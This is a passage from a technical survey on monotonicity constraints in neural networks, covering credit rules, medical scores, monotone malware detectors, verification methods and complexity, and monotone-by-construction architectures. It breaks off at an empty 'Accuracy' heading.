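The main American rules on refusing credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that turns down an applicant to state its principal reasons. Under the official interpretation, as described in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the reasons must relate to factors that the scoring system actually used, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A 2026 rule changed other parts of Regulation B but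 left these notice requirements in place. They do not forbid a score that falls as income rises.

Regulation B comes closest to requiring a direction in its rule on age. A scoring system may use age as a predictor only if it does not treat an elderly applicant's age (62 or over) as a negative factor. This rule compares older applicants with younger ones but does not require the score to rise steadily with age, and below 62 the score may go up and down.

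Lenders still have a good practical reason to want monotone scores. Suppose a lender gives low income as the reason for a refusal. If the score is not monotone in income, the applicant could return with a higher income and get a lower score, which would make the stated reason misleading. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) argues for this reason that monotonicity in the relevant inputs "should be a general requirement" for credit models. The relevant inputs may be only some of those a model uses. In the paper's example, knowledge of the subject suggested a direction for six of the ten inputs, and the modellers left the other four unconstrained.

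Researchers disagree about whether monotonicity makes a score fair. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* treats monotone constraints as the way to ensure fairness in credit scoring. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), also about credit risk, warns that "a monotonicity guarantee is not a fairness guarantee". The warning is right, because a score can rise with income in every district of a city and still require people in one district to earn twice as much for the same score. Monotonicity rules out one kind of unfairness, in which an applicant scores lower than an otherwise identical applicant with a lower income.

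### Medicine: turning points and misleading data

Many medical measurements indicate danger at both extremes, which violates the premise that the output should move in one direction over the input's whole range. The National Early Warning Score, which British hospitals use to detect deteriorating patients, gives 0 points for a temperature between 36.1 and 38.0 °C, 2 points for 39.1 °C or more, and 3 points for 35.0 °C or less. A network that had to be monotone in temperature could not reproduce these scores.

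Changing the inputs can solve the problem. The developer replaces the temperature with two numbers, the degrees below 36.1 and the degrees above 38.0. A temperature of 35.0 becomes (1.1, 0) and one of 39.5 becomes (0, 1.5). The risk should now rise with each number. However, somebody has to supply the two turning points, which takes more medical knowledge than saying whether the risk rises or falls with an input.

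The direction may also depend on another input. For most patients, a higher oxygen level in the blood never adds points to the score. Doctors use a separate scale for some patients with lung disease, for whom too much oxygen is harmful. On that scale, a patient receiving extra oxygen gets 3 points for a saturation of 97% or more, the same as for 83% or less. A developer would have to state a different requirement for each group.

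It is more troubling when doctors know the direction but the data show the opposite. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes an example. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a model made of readable rules, trained on the same data, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern and nobody could tell what else it had learned.

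A monotone constraint would have prevented the model from treating asthma as protective, but would not have taught it how dangerous asthma is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one patient in ten had asthma, and that 6% of patients with asthma died, compared with 12% of those without it. If asthma is the only input and the model may not let it lower the risk, the model fits the data best by ignoring asthma and predicting the overall average, 11.4%, for everyone. If patients with asthma would have had a 20% risk of dying if they had stayed at home, that prediction is still far too low for them.

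With more inputs, the constraint might not achieve even that. A network could identify asthma from a patient's medication or wheezing and lower the predicted risk, without violating monotonicity in the asthma input. The underlying problem is that treatment was not among the inputs, so nobody could hold it fixed. The data recorded how patients fared with the care they received, while the hospitals needed to know how they would fare at home. The constraint is a sensible precaution here, but solving the problem requires data on how patients fare at home. The constraint also helps only with inputs whose direction somebody thinks to check, and in this case people found the problem because they could read the model.

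### When "all else fixed" describes nobody

Holding all other inputs fixed can be impossible when the inputs depend on one another. Suppose a credit network receives an applicant's card debt c, mortgage debt m and total debt t = c + m. The bank requires that more card debt never raise the score. If c rises while m and t stay the same, t no longer equals c + m.

The usual definition can then give the wrong verdict in either direction:

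- The score c − 2t violates the property, because it rises with c when t is fixed. But borrowing 1 more on a card adds 1 to both c and t, so the applicant's score falls by 1, as the bank wanted.
- The score 2t − c satisfies the property. But borrowing 1 more on a card raises the applicant's score by 1.

Excluding records that don't add up makes the problem worse, because no two of the remaining records differ only in card debt. There is then nothing to compare, so every network passes.

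The developer can instead describe the change as it really happens:

f(c + d, m, t + d) ≤ f(c, m, t) for every d ≥ 0

This compares only applicants who could exist. It is still a condition on pairs of inputs, and the same kind of two-copy query can express it. Wurm mentions earlier research on a similarly general form of monotonicity, in which the order between two inputs depends on weighted sums of their components. To write such a condition, the developer has to know how the inputs are connected.

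Often the connection between inputs is only a tendency. Age and years of work experience rise together, but no formula links them. A verifier that treats them as independent will consider a 25-year-old with 40 years of experience. A counterexample involving such a person does violate the property the developer specified, but it will never affect a real applicant. An expert has to decide whether a counterexample matters, as the aircraft engineers did when their properties failed.

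### Malware: a direction set by the attacker

In computer security, the direction of a monotonicity requirement can come from what an attacker can do. A malware detector often receives a list of a file's features, such as the library functions it imports. Attackers can easily add imports that the program never uses, but removing an import is harder, since the malicious part may need it. The file is just as malicious after the addition, so the detector's verdict should not change from malicious to benign.

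*Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) turned this into a guarantee. Suppose the detector flags a file x, written f(x) = 1. If an attacker can only raise features, the changed file x′ satisfies x ≤ x′. If f is also increasing in every feature, then f(x′) ≥ f(x) = 1, so the detector still flags the file. This holds even if the attacker knows the detector completely and makes as many additions as they like. Such a guarantee suits malware detection better than one that covers only changes within a fixed radius. As *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) points out, a victim does not look at a program's code, so an attacker has no reason to keep the changes small.

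The difficult part is choosing features that attackers can change in only one direction. Incer and colleagues went through 13 categories of yes-or-no features and kept all or part of eight. They dropped features that attackers can switch both on and off, such as the network addresses a program contacts. They also redesigned some features:

- The digital signature feature is 1 when a given trusted company has not signed the file, because removing a signature is easy and obtaining one is hard.
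- Attackers can switch between tools that hide a program's contents, which would turn one feature off and another on. A single feature therefore records whether the file uses any such tool.
- Counts of file operations become a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the program opened at least 32 files.

Incer and colleagues trained the monotonic detector, an ensemble of decision trees, at five points in time and tested it on later files. On average it caught 61.9% of malware and wrongly flagged 1.0% of harmless files. An ordinary detector caught 74.6% and wrongly flagged 0.9%. They call this gap of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. The ordinary detector also used the features that the monotonic one discarded, so some of the gap comes from losing those features rather than from monotonicity. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

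A hybrid that flags a file if either detector flags it recovers most of the loss. One version caught 73% of malware at a false alarm rate of about 1%. The monotone detector caught 56%, and attackers cannot hide those files from it by adding features, though they could still try to hide the other 17%.

Microsoft adopted the idea in its antivirus product in late 2018 and likewise runs monotone models alongside ordinary ones. The company reports that the monotone models catch less malware overall, but that one of them protects an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model catches.

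Microsoft's experience also casts doubt on one of the assumptions from 2018. Attackers do get trusted signatures, for example by impersonating real businesses to certificate authorities. A detector that treats unsigned files as more suspicious could miss their signed malware. Microsoft's monotone models avoid this by ignoring signatures.

### What happens when attackers can also remove features

The guarantee disappears if attackers can lower a feature. Gimenez and colleagues tested this with EMBER, a standard set of features for Windows programs that includes the proportion of each byte value in a file. Adding bytes of one value lowers the proportions of all the others, so an attacker can reduce these features by adding to the file. The researchers ran eight attacks on 200 malicious files that each detector had recognised. A network that was monotone in features attackers could lower resisted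 all the attacks on only 71.5% of the files, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network.

They also tried 40 features chosen by hand to be hard for attackers to reduce. With these features, no attack evaded either network, so the monotone network's guarantee against such attacks prevented no additional evasions. The ordinary network was also much better at telling malware from harmless files. It scored 89.9% and the monotone network 69.0%, on a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect separation 100%.

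A third approach learns suitable features from examples of attacks. If attackers replace calls to one function with calls to an equivalent one, the count of calls to the first falls and the count for the second rises, but their sum stays the same. This approach places a layer that can form such sums in front of a monotone network. The combined network scored 93.0% and resisted the attacks on 96.0% of the files. It gives a guarantee only against changes that the examples cover.

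Gimenez and colleagues also prove that every detector that resists a given set of changes is a monotone function of some suitable features. The proof constructs these features from the scores of a detector that is already robust, so it does not show how to find them without one.

How often attackers can remove features depends on the type of file. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) notes that deletions, like insertions, are often easy, and trains its classifiers to withstand both.

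### The price of ignoring good signs

A monotone detector cannot treat any feature as a sign that a file is harmless, which limits its accuracy however well the developer trains it. If a harmless app has every feature of a malicious one plus a few more, the harmless app's score must be at least as high, so the detector can't flag the malicious app without flagging the harmless one too. The correct labels are monotone when an attacker adds features to a file, but not necessarily across unrelated files.

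Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, measured this problem for Android apps. It affected 32% of the malware when detectors used only 10,000 selected features, but 3% when they used every feature. Their detector, MalSets, therefore uses the text of every feature, including those that never appeared in training.

The table shows how much monotonicity reduced the performance of four kinds of detector on apps from Google Play. The researchers trained the detectors on apps from 2021, updated them monthly and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

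| Detector | F1, ordinary version | F1, monotone version | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5 | 23.6 | 22.8% |
| Decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37.2% |
| Standard neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 64.9% |
| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20.2% |

No attack evaded any of the monotone versions, even when attackers added up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each malicious app. The strongest attack made every ordinary version in the table miss more than 95% of the malicious apps it had detected before.

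The monotone version of MalSets is a better choice than the ordinary one if nearly all attackers adapt to the detector, but a worse one if few do. Herzog and colleagues also simulated a world in which every malicious app contained such additions and analysts labelled 400 apps a month to retrain the detectors. The ordinary version fell from 48.1 to 36.7, or to 30.3 against a more persistent attacker, while the monotone version stayed at 38.4. The monotone version does not protect against attackers who remove malicious features or tamper with the training data.

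### Other properties for security classifiers

Attackers can easily set some features to any value, and requiring monotonicity in either direction does not help with those features. Chen and colleagues therefore define four more properties to use alongside monotonicity. All five apply to every possible input.

| Property | What must hold | What the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Raising a feature never lowers the score (or never raises it) | Features and directions |
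| Stability | Changing one chosen feature moves the score by at most c | Features and c |
| High confidence | An input flagged with confidence of at least δ stays flagged when only cheap features change | Cheap features and δ |
| Redundancy | An input flagged with confidence of at least δ stays flagged unless the attacker changes something in every group of cheap features | Groups and δ |
| Small neighbourhood | If no feature changes by more than ε standard deviations, the score changes by at most c·ε | ε and c |

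Chen and colleagues choose the direction of monotonicity for a feature based on either how suspicious the feature is or how expensive it is to fake. For example, a web page that runs more background tasks is more likely to be using its visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency, so its score should rise with the number of tasks. Fake Twitter accounts with many followers are expensive, so a spam score that falls as the number of followers rises makes spammers pay to look honest. This works even if the number of followers isn't a reliable sign of honesty.

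The other four properties require numbers, which are harder to justify than the directions that monotonicity requires. As with confidence thresholds, a developer could satisfy stability and the small neighbourhood property just by dividing all scores by a large constant, but this has no effect on monotonicity.

Chen and colleagues trained a detector of Twitter spam accounts to satisfy all five properties and proved that it did. Its detection rate was 5.4% lower than that of an ordinary ensemble of decision trees, and its false alarm rate was 0.1% higher. The detector is a sum of simple if-then rules rather than a neural network. They chose this form partly because a verifier can check it.

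## Checking whether a trained network is monotone

Raising one input of a neural network can raise the output in one place and lower it in another, depending on which ReLUs are active. This happens even in the small network

g(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5) + 0.2

Its slope in x1, meaning the change in the output per unit of x1, takes three values:

- Where only the first ReLU is active, the slope is +1.
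- Where only the second is active, it is −1.
- Where both or neither are active, it is 0.

The slope of g in x1 is −1 on about 44% of the square of possible inputs, so g is not increasing in x1. For example, g(0, 0.6) = 0.1 but g(0.6, 0.6) = −0.5. Even so, its decision at (0.6, 0.2) is locally robust.

For x2, the weights alone settle the question. Raising x2 lowers what the first ReLU receives and raises what the second subtracts, so g can only fall or stay the same. In general, a developer can multiply the weights along each path from an input to the output. If no product is negative, the network is increasing in that input. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, call this sign verification. It is quick, but it misses many monotone networks. Consider

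k(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5)

The path through the second ReLU has a negative product, but k still rises with x1 until x1 + x2 reaches 0.5 and then stays level, because the second ReLU is active only when the first is. In one of the networks that Liu and colleagues trained to be monotone, 42,972 of 100,000 paths had negative products.

### Bounding the smallest slope

Liu and colleagues therefore look for the smallest slope anywhere in the input range. If it is at least 0, the network is increasing. In a network with one hidden layer, each active ReLU adds a fixed amount to the slope and each inactive one adds nothing. They give each ReLU a variable z that is 1 when the ReLU is active and 0 otherwise, and use linear inequalities to tie z to the inputs. This produces a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, that standard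 solvers can handle.

Both g and k have the slope z1 − z2 in x1. For g, the input (0, 0.6) allows z1 = 0 and z2 = 1, so the minimum slope is −1. For k, z2 = 1 requires x1 + x2 to be at least 0.5, which forces z1 = 1. The minimum slope is therefore 0, and the program proves that k is increasing.

The solver does not always have to find the exact minimum, because any lower bound of 0 or more is a proof. The easiest bound to compute comes from letting each z be a fraction. For k this bound is −0.75, which proves nothing, so the solver has to split the problem into cases.

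A negative minimum is slightly less reliable than a proof, because when a ReLU receives exactly 0, the inequalities allow z to be either 0 or 1. For example, the function ReLU(x) − 0.5·ReLU(x) never decreases, since it equals 0.5·ReLU(x). But at x = 0 the program can count the first ReLU as inactive and the second as active, and report a slope of −0.5. A developer should therefore confirm a violation by running the network on two nearby inputs.

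Deeper networks are much harder to check with this method. A path adds to the slope only if every ReLU along it is active, so the program needs a variable for each path. Three hidden layers of 20 neurons have 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 paths, and Liu and colleagues write that solvers cannot check a network of this size within a time limit such as an hour. They instead split a deep network into two-layer blocks and check each block separately. If every block is increasing, so is the whole network, but an increasing network can also contain blocks that are not increasing. For example, two blocks that each reverse the sign of their input make an increasing network, but both fail the check.

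The remedy is to train the network so that its blocks pass the check, by penalizing negative slopes at 1,024 randomly chosen inputs. If the network then fails the check, the developer multiplies the strength of the penalty by ten and trains again. The penalty alone does not guarantee monotonicity, but the final check covers every input in the range.

Liu and colleagues tried this on four tasks and compared the results with up to six other ways of making a model monotone. The table gives accuracy for the first three tasks and prediction error for the last, where lower is better.

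| Task | Inputs | Monotone inputs | Parameters | Result | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 13 | 4 | 23,112 | 68.8% | 68.5% |
| Loan defaults | 28 | 5 | 8,502 | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 4 and an image | 2 | 12,792 | 66.3% | 65.4% |
| Comments on blog posts | 276 | 8 | 8,492 | 0.158 | 0.161 |

The differences are small. The largest of the three accuracy leads, on X-rays, comes from training the part of the network that processes the image. The other methods left that part fixed, and the parameter count excludes it. With that part fixed, the network scored 62.3%, below every competitor. The experiment does show that certified networks need not be less accurate than the alternatives. The checks were also fast at this scale, taking less than four seconds on a 48-core computer for a network with 100 neurons in its first layer.

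### Searching for a violating pair

Another approach is to ask a solver for two input points that differ only in the chosen feature, where the point with the higher value gets the lower output. In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) give this two-copy query to a solver for logical formulas that contain linear arithmetic. The search is complete for ReLU networks, meaning that it finds such a pair if one exists.

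Two copies of the network contain twice as many ReLUs, but the search never has to multiply their states together. For three layers of 20 neurons, it involves 120 on-or-off choices, compared with 8,000 path variables. The search can still be slow. Sivaraman and colleagues used networks with three layers of 12 or 16 neurons each. For a network that predicts the fuel economy of cars, finding the worst violating pair for a single input took 48 minutes.

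Starting from one known record is far easier, because only the chosen inputs of the second record are unknown. These searches took seconds, so the researchers could run one for every record in their test data. The fuel network should predict fewer miles per gallon for heavier cars, but the searches found a violation in weight for 6.4% of the cars. They found one in engine displacement for 53%. For a heart disease network whose output should increase with blood pressure and cholesterol, they found violations for 98.9% of the records. These figures count violations of any size, including ones too small to matter to a patient or a driver.

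Changing one input at a time from a particular record can miss monotonicity violations around it. Liu and colleagues found a defendant in the COMPAS data whose predicted risk was monotone when any one of four conviction counts changed alone, but rose when several counts were lowered together. Checking one input at a time is enough only if it is done from every possible record, not just the defendant's own.

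### Repairing a network that fails

Sivaraman and colleagues also use the search to correct the network's outputs at prediction time. Suppose the network's output g(x1, x2) should increase with x1. The upper envelope returns the highest output that g gives for any value of x1 up to the current one, with x2 unchanged. Raising x1 only adds values to the search, so the corrected output can never fall. The lower envelope returns the lowest output for any value of x1 from the current one upwards.

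Both envelopes are monotone, but they can lead to opposite decisions. At (0, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.6), g returns 0.1 and −0.5. The upper envelope returns 0.1 at both points and accepts both, while the lower envelope returns −0.5 and rejects both. The lower envelope fits the training data for g better, because it classifies all four examples correctly, while the upper envelope accepts the two that g should reject. Sivaraman and colleagues chose whichever envelope fitted the training data better, and accuracy on test data hardly changed. The heart disease network stayed at 85%.

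When predictions must be monotone in several inputs, the solver must vary all of those inputs in one search, because taking the highest result of separate searches can produce a function that still violates monotonicity. The method's main drawback is that it has to run a solver for every prediction. This added a few seconds per prediction for the small networks in the experiments, and the delay grows with network size.

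The second repair is retraining. For each training record, the solver finds the partners that reveal the worst violations, and the developer adds them to the training data. The partners have no labels, so Sivaraman and colleagues assign them. When the network predicts a number, they give the record and its partners the average of the network's predictions for them. When it predicts a class, they give each partner the label of the original record. The rule for classes is crude, because if a healthy patient's record reappears with much higher cholesterol and the label "healthy", the network may learn to ignore cholesterol.

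Retraining reduced the number of violations in the test data by 62% on average, but rarely to zero, so it provides no guarantee without the envelope. It also improved some predictions. The mean squared error of a network for Boston house prices fell from 14.4 to 11.7 when the researchers retrained it on violations involving the crime rate, although the results varied by almost 3 between test splits. But when the researchers selected the networks with the fewest violations instead of the lowest training error, the corrected predictions became worse than those of the original network with its envelope.

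### Testing a model from the outside

The methods so far need the network's weights. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, test models that they can only run. Their method, verification-based testing, works on a stand-in:

1. Run the model on many inputs, most of them random, and record its answers.
2. Train a decision tree to imitate those answers.
3. Use a solver to find pairs of inputs on which the tree violates monotonicity.
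4. Run the real model on these pairs. If one of them violates monotonicity there too, report it.
5. Otherwise, add the model's answers to the data, retrain the tree and search again.

The method reports no false alarms, because it checks each violation on the real model before reporting it. But if it finds no violations, the model may still have some that do not appear in the tree.

Sharma and Wehrheim trained nine kinds of model on ten data sets. They compared their method with adaptive random testing, which spreads its test pairs widely over the input space, and with property-based testing, which generates random cases with a standard tool.

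| Models | Number tested | Verification-based | Adaptive random | Property-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| LightGBM with monotone constraints | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All nine kinds | 90 | 68 | 58 | 42 |

The last three columns count the models in which each method found a violation. LightGBM builds ensembles of decision trees, and its monotonicity constraints should have made violations impossible. With random testing alone, these constraints would have appeared to work. However, random testing found violations in nine models where verification-based testing found none. These models were inaccurate, and the trees trained to imitate them apparently did so poorly.

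Some of the violations may be due to a doubtful requirement rather than a bad model. The researchers relied partly on their own assumptions to choose the monotone inputs. For a model that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000, they required the prediction to rise with age, which is questionable for people near retirement.

Testing can also estimate how often violations occur. *Learning to Bound* (2026) studies networks that predict an upper bound on the best solution a search program can still find. This bound should never rise as the program fixes more choices. A standard network violated this rule in 28.3% of 3,000 pairs of successive search steps, while a network whose design guarantees monotonicity never did.

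### Larger networks

Bound propagation, the fast technique behind most robustness verifiers, can also bound slopes. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) applies it to a network that predicts income level. For each input, the method computes a range that contains the slope of the prediction everywhere in a region around a person's record. If the whole range is above 0, the prediction increases with that input throughout the region. The method is sound but not complete, so it can fail to prove monotonicity where it holds. The experiment covered only the regions around 100 test records, so it doesn't show whether the network is monotone elsewhere.

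The yearly verification competition gives an idea of the network sizes that researchers now attempt. According to Ladner and colleagues, its monotonicity benchmark, new in 2026, covers 31 ACAS Xu networks with about 13,000 parameters each. Tools have about 100 seconds per question, and six of the competition's 13 tools entered this benchmark. These networks have fewer parameters than the COMPAS network from 2020, but that network had special training to make its blocks pass the check.

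The older benchmark on database and video-streaming networks also includes monotonicity questions. Kaulen and colleagues report that its proposers had to adapt the networks and specifications because the original applications were hard to verify. Its networks have between 33,000 and 37 million parameters, but that range includes networks for looking up database entries, which have no monotonicity questions. The largest network with a monotonicity question may therefore be much smaller.

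### Why no known method is always fast

In September 2026, Wurm proved that checking monotonicity is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. Interval verification, the problem of deciding whether a network's outputs stay within given bounds for all inputs in a given range, belongs to the same class.

Checking whether a ReLU network is monotone is co-NP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. For a network that is not monotone, the proof lists which ReLUs are active on each of two inputs that together violate monotonicity. Once that list is fixed, only linear inequalities remain, which a computer can solve quickly. "Complete" means that every other problem in co-NP can be translated quickly into this one, so a method that was fast for every network would give a fast method for every problem in co-NP.

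Wurm proves this by turning a logical formula into a network:

1. Start with a formula made of clauses joined by "and", such as "(a or b) and (not a or c)". Deciding that no choice of true and false values satisfies such a formula is a standard co-NP-complete problem.
2. Build a ReLU network ĝ, unrelated to the example g, with one input for each variable and an output between 0 and 1. If nothing satisfies the formula, ĝ is 0 everywhere. If something does, ĝ reaches 1 on some input.
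3. Add an input t between 0 and 1 and one more ReLU, so that the new network computes ReLU(ĝ(z) − t), where z stands for the inputs of ĝ.
4. If nothing satisfies the formula, the output is ReLU(−t) = 0 for every z and t. It never falls as t rises, so the network is increasing in t.
5. If something satisfies the formula, choose z so that ĝ(z) = 1. The output then falls from 1 at t = 0 to 0 at t = 1, so the network is not increasing in t.

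The network ĝ scores each clause between 0 and 1, adds the scores, subtracts one less than the number of clauses, and applies a ReLU. For the formula "a and not a", any input gives at least one of the two clauses a score of 0. The total is then at most 1, so ĝ = ReLU(total − 1) = 0, as it should for an unsatisfiable formula. The network's size grows only in proportion to the length of the formula, so a fast monotonicity checker would also be a fast satisfiability checker.

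Wurm acknowledges that the classification for ReLU networks was already known. An earlier study of rules extracted from networks had shown that checking monotonicity rules is co-NP-complete, and its rules were more general. Wurm's proof adds an explicit construction that uses only ReLUs, with no separate threshold activation, and extends to other activation functions.

This result concerns the hardest networks of each size. It gives good reason to doubt that anyone will find a method that is fast on every network, but it does not predict how long a check will take on a particular credit model, because a network that a bank trains on loan records is unlike one that encodes a difficult logical formula. Interval verification is just as hard in the worst case, yet the best tool in the 2026 competition settled 94% of the main track's questions.

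Checking monotonicity can take longer than certifying local robustness, even though both problems are in the same complexity class. Wurm's statement that checking monotonicity "costs exactly what robustness certification costs" is therefore true of the class but misleading about running times. A local robustness question covers a small region, in which many ReLUs never change state. A monotonicity question usually covers the whole input range and two runs of the network, so far more ReLUs remain undecided.

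### Sigmoid networks

When a network uses the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a smooth S-shaped curve, instead of the ReLU, a verifier can no longer divide the problem into a finite number of linear cases. Wurm shows that checking monotonicity is then at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has no real solution, which researchers believe is harder than any problem in co-NP. According to Wurm, this explains why existing checkers either accept only piecewise linear models or give up completeness.

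Sound checks are still possible. Liu and colleagues divide the sigmoid's input range into intervals and replace its slope in each with fixed lower and upper bounds, which turns the problem back into a mixed-integer program. Narrower intervals give tighter bounds but add variables, and a monotone network may fail the check if its true slope comes close to 0.

*A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (2024) combines the signs of slopes with a bound on how fast the slopes can change. Suppose the slope at some input is 0.3 and can change by at most 2 per unit of distance. Then the slope is positive everywhere less than 0.15 away from that input. If such regions cover the whole input range, the network is monotone. The argument requires a smooth activation function, because the slope of a ReLU network can jump from positive to negative at a single point.

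## Networks that are monotone by construction, and what this makes provable

Some network designs stay monotone whatever values training gives the weights, so a developer does not have to search the trained network for violations. The simplest combines non-negative weights with an increasing activation such as the ReLU. Researchers have known about this design since the early 1990s, as Runje and Shankaranarayana (2022) note in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*.

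A short proof in *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) follows an increase through the network one layer at a time:

1. Raise one input and leave the others unchanged.
2. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies its inputs by non-negative weights and adds the results, so its sum can't fall.
3. The activation is increasing, so the neuron's output can't fall either.
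4. The next layer therefore receives numbers of which none has fallen, and the same argument applies to it and to every later layer.

Ordinary training would make some weights negative. A common solution is to let training adjust an unconstrained number and use its square or absolute value as the weight. *Learning Monotone Dynamics by Neural Networks* (2020) describes a cruder method, which resets negative weights to zero, or to small random numbers near zero, after each training step.

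Most applications need monotonicity in only some of the inputs. In the first layer, Runje and Shankaranarayana use non-negative weights for inputs that should raise the output, non-positive weights for those that should lower it, and unrestricted weights for the rest. All weights in later layers must be non-negative. A complicated input with no monotonicity requirement, such as an image, can first pass through any ordinary network.

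### What ReLU networks with non-negative weights cannot compute

The previous section used a small network with a negative weight that is nevertheless increasing:

k(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5)

No ReLU network with only non-negative weights, however large, can compute a function that rises with x1 + x2 until the sum reaches 0.5 and then stays level. Such networks are always convex, because the ReLU is convex and increasing, and both adding convex functions with non-negative weights and applying a ReLU to a convex function give another convex function. The graph of a convex function never rises above the line segment between any two of its points, so its slope can grow but never shrink, whereas this function's slope drops to zero.

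A convex network cannot approximate even a function as simple as min(x, 1) arbitrarily well. This function rises from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. Suppose a convex network stays within e of it for every x between 0 and 2. The network's value is then at most e at x = 0 and at most 1 + e at x = 2. By convexity, its value at x = 1 is at most the average of those two bounds, 0.5 + e. But that value must also be at least 1 − e, so e is at least 0.25. The straight line 0.25 + x/2 achieves this minimum error, and adding neurons cannot reduce it.

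This is a serious restriction for a credit score. Each additional 1,000 of income would have to raise the score by at least as much as the previous 1,000 did, but a bank may well want extra income to matter less once income is already high.

Networks with non-negative weights and a bounded activation, such as the sigmoid, can level off and can approximate any continuous monotone function. But they are hard to train. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) explain in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* that badly chosen starting weights can push many neurons onto the flat parts of the activation curve, where training hardly changes them. The network's output is also bounded, so it can't continue a trend beyond the training data.

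### Designs that can level off

Joseph Sill's 1997 min-max networks divide linear functions with non-negative weights into groups, take the largest value in each group, and output the smallest of those values. Both operations preserve monotonicity, and the minimum allows the function to level off. For example, min(x, 1) needs only two groups, one containing x and the other containing the constant 1. The drawback is that each training example adjusts only the one linear function that determines the output for that input. Runje and Shankaranarayana consider these networks very difficult to train. A 2024 version by Christian Igel replaces the minimum and maximum with smooth approximations.

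A lattice is a table of values at the points of a grid, and the network interpolates between them. The network is monotone if no stored value is smaller than its lower neighbour's in any direction. For example, with grid points at 0, 1 and 2 and the values 0, 1 and 1, interpolation gives min(x, 1) exactly. The table grows quickly with the number of inputs, and 20 inputs with two grid points each require 1,048,576 values. The deep lattice networks that You and colleagues introduced in 2017 therefore combine lattices with adjustable curves for single inputs in several layers. Runje and Shankaranarayana describe these networks as the most widely used method in practice, but also as rigid and needing very many parameters.

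Runje and Shankaranarayana's solution keeps the non-negative weights but changes the activations. In each layer, some neurons use the ReLU, others use min(0, z), and the rest clip z to the range from −1 to 1. All three functions are increasing, but min(0, z) is concave, meaning that its slope never increases as z grows. One such neuron is enough to represent the example, because min(x, 1) = 1 + min(0, x − 1).

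Sartor and colleagues prove that the bounded function is unnecessary. Layers that alternate between the ReLU and its mirror image can match any monotone function on any finite set of points, and four layers are enough regardless of the number of inputs. They also show that plain ReLUs suffice if all the weights are non-positive and the number of layers is even. Each layer reverses the direction of monotonicity, so an even number of layers restores it. For example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) equals min(x, 1) and uses the weight −1 twice.

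The final design removes the sign restriction. A positive weight multiplies ReLU(z) and a negative weight multiplies ReLU(−z). Since ReLU(−z) falls as z rises, multiplying it by a negative weight gives a term that rises. Training can then change the weights freely.

A different approach limits how steep the network can be and then adds a linear term. Kitouni, Nolte and Williams introduced it in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021) and developed it further in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (Nolte, Kitouni and Williams, 2023). Suppose the slope of a network in each input always lies between −λ and λ. Adding λ·xj to the output moves the slope in input j to between 0 and 2λ, so the new function never decreases as xj increases. The running example g has slopes of −1, 0 and 1 in x1, so g + x1 never decreases as x1 increases. Between (0, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.6), g falls from 0.1 to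 −0.5, while g + x1 is 0.1 at both points.

Two details determine whether this design can represent enough functions:

- The limit must apply to each slope separately. A limit of λ on their combined Euclidean length would rule out slopes of −λ in two inputs at once, and after the tilt the network could not be flat in both.
- The activation must not weaken the slopes. ReLU networks whose layers all have a norm of at most 1 cannot even reproduce |x|. Nolte and colleagues therefore use an activation that sorts the numbers in small groups, which changes their order but not their size.

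The developer has to choose λ, and if it is too small, the network cannot follow a steep trend. But the steepness limit also gives a safe radius around every input, as in the Lipschitz networks described earlier.

The LHCb experiment at CERN has used this design since 2022 to decide which particle collisions to keep. Collisions occur 40 million times a second and produce far too much data to store. The physicists want unusual collisions to score higher, since these might reveal unknown physics. Their simulated training data contain unusual collisions mainly as examples of detector faults, so an ordinary network could learn to discard the collisions they are looking for. The monotone network can't learn to score a collision lower for being more unusual in the inputs the physicists have chosen.

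### Accuracy

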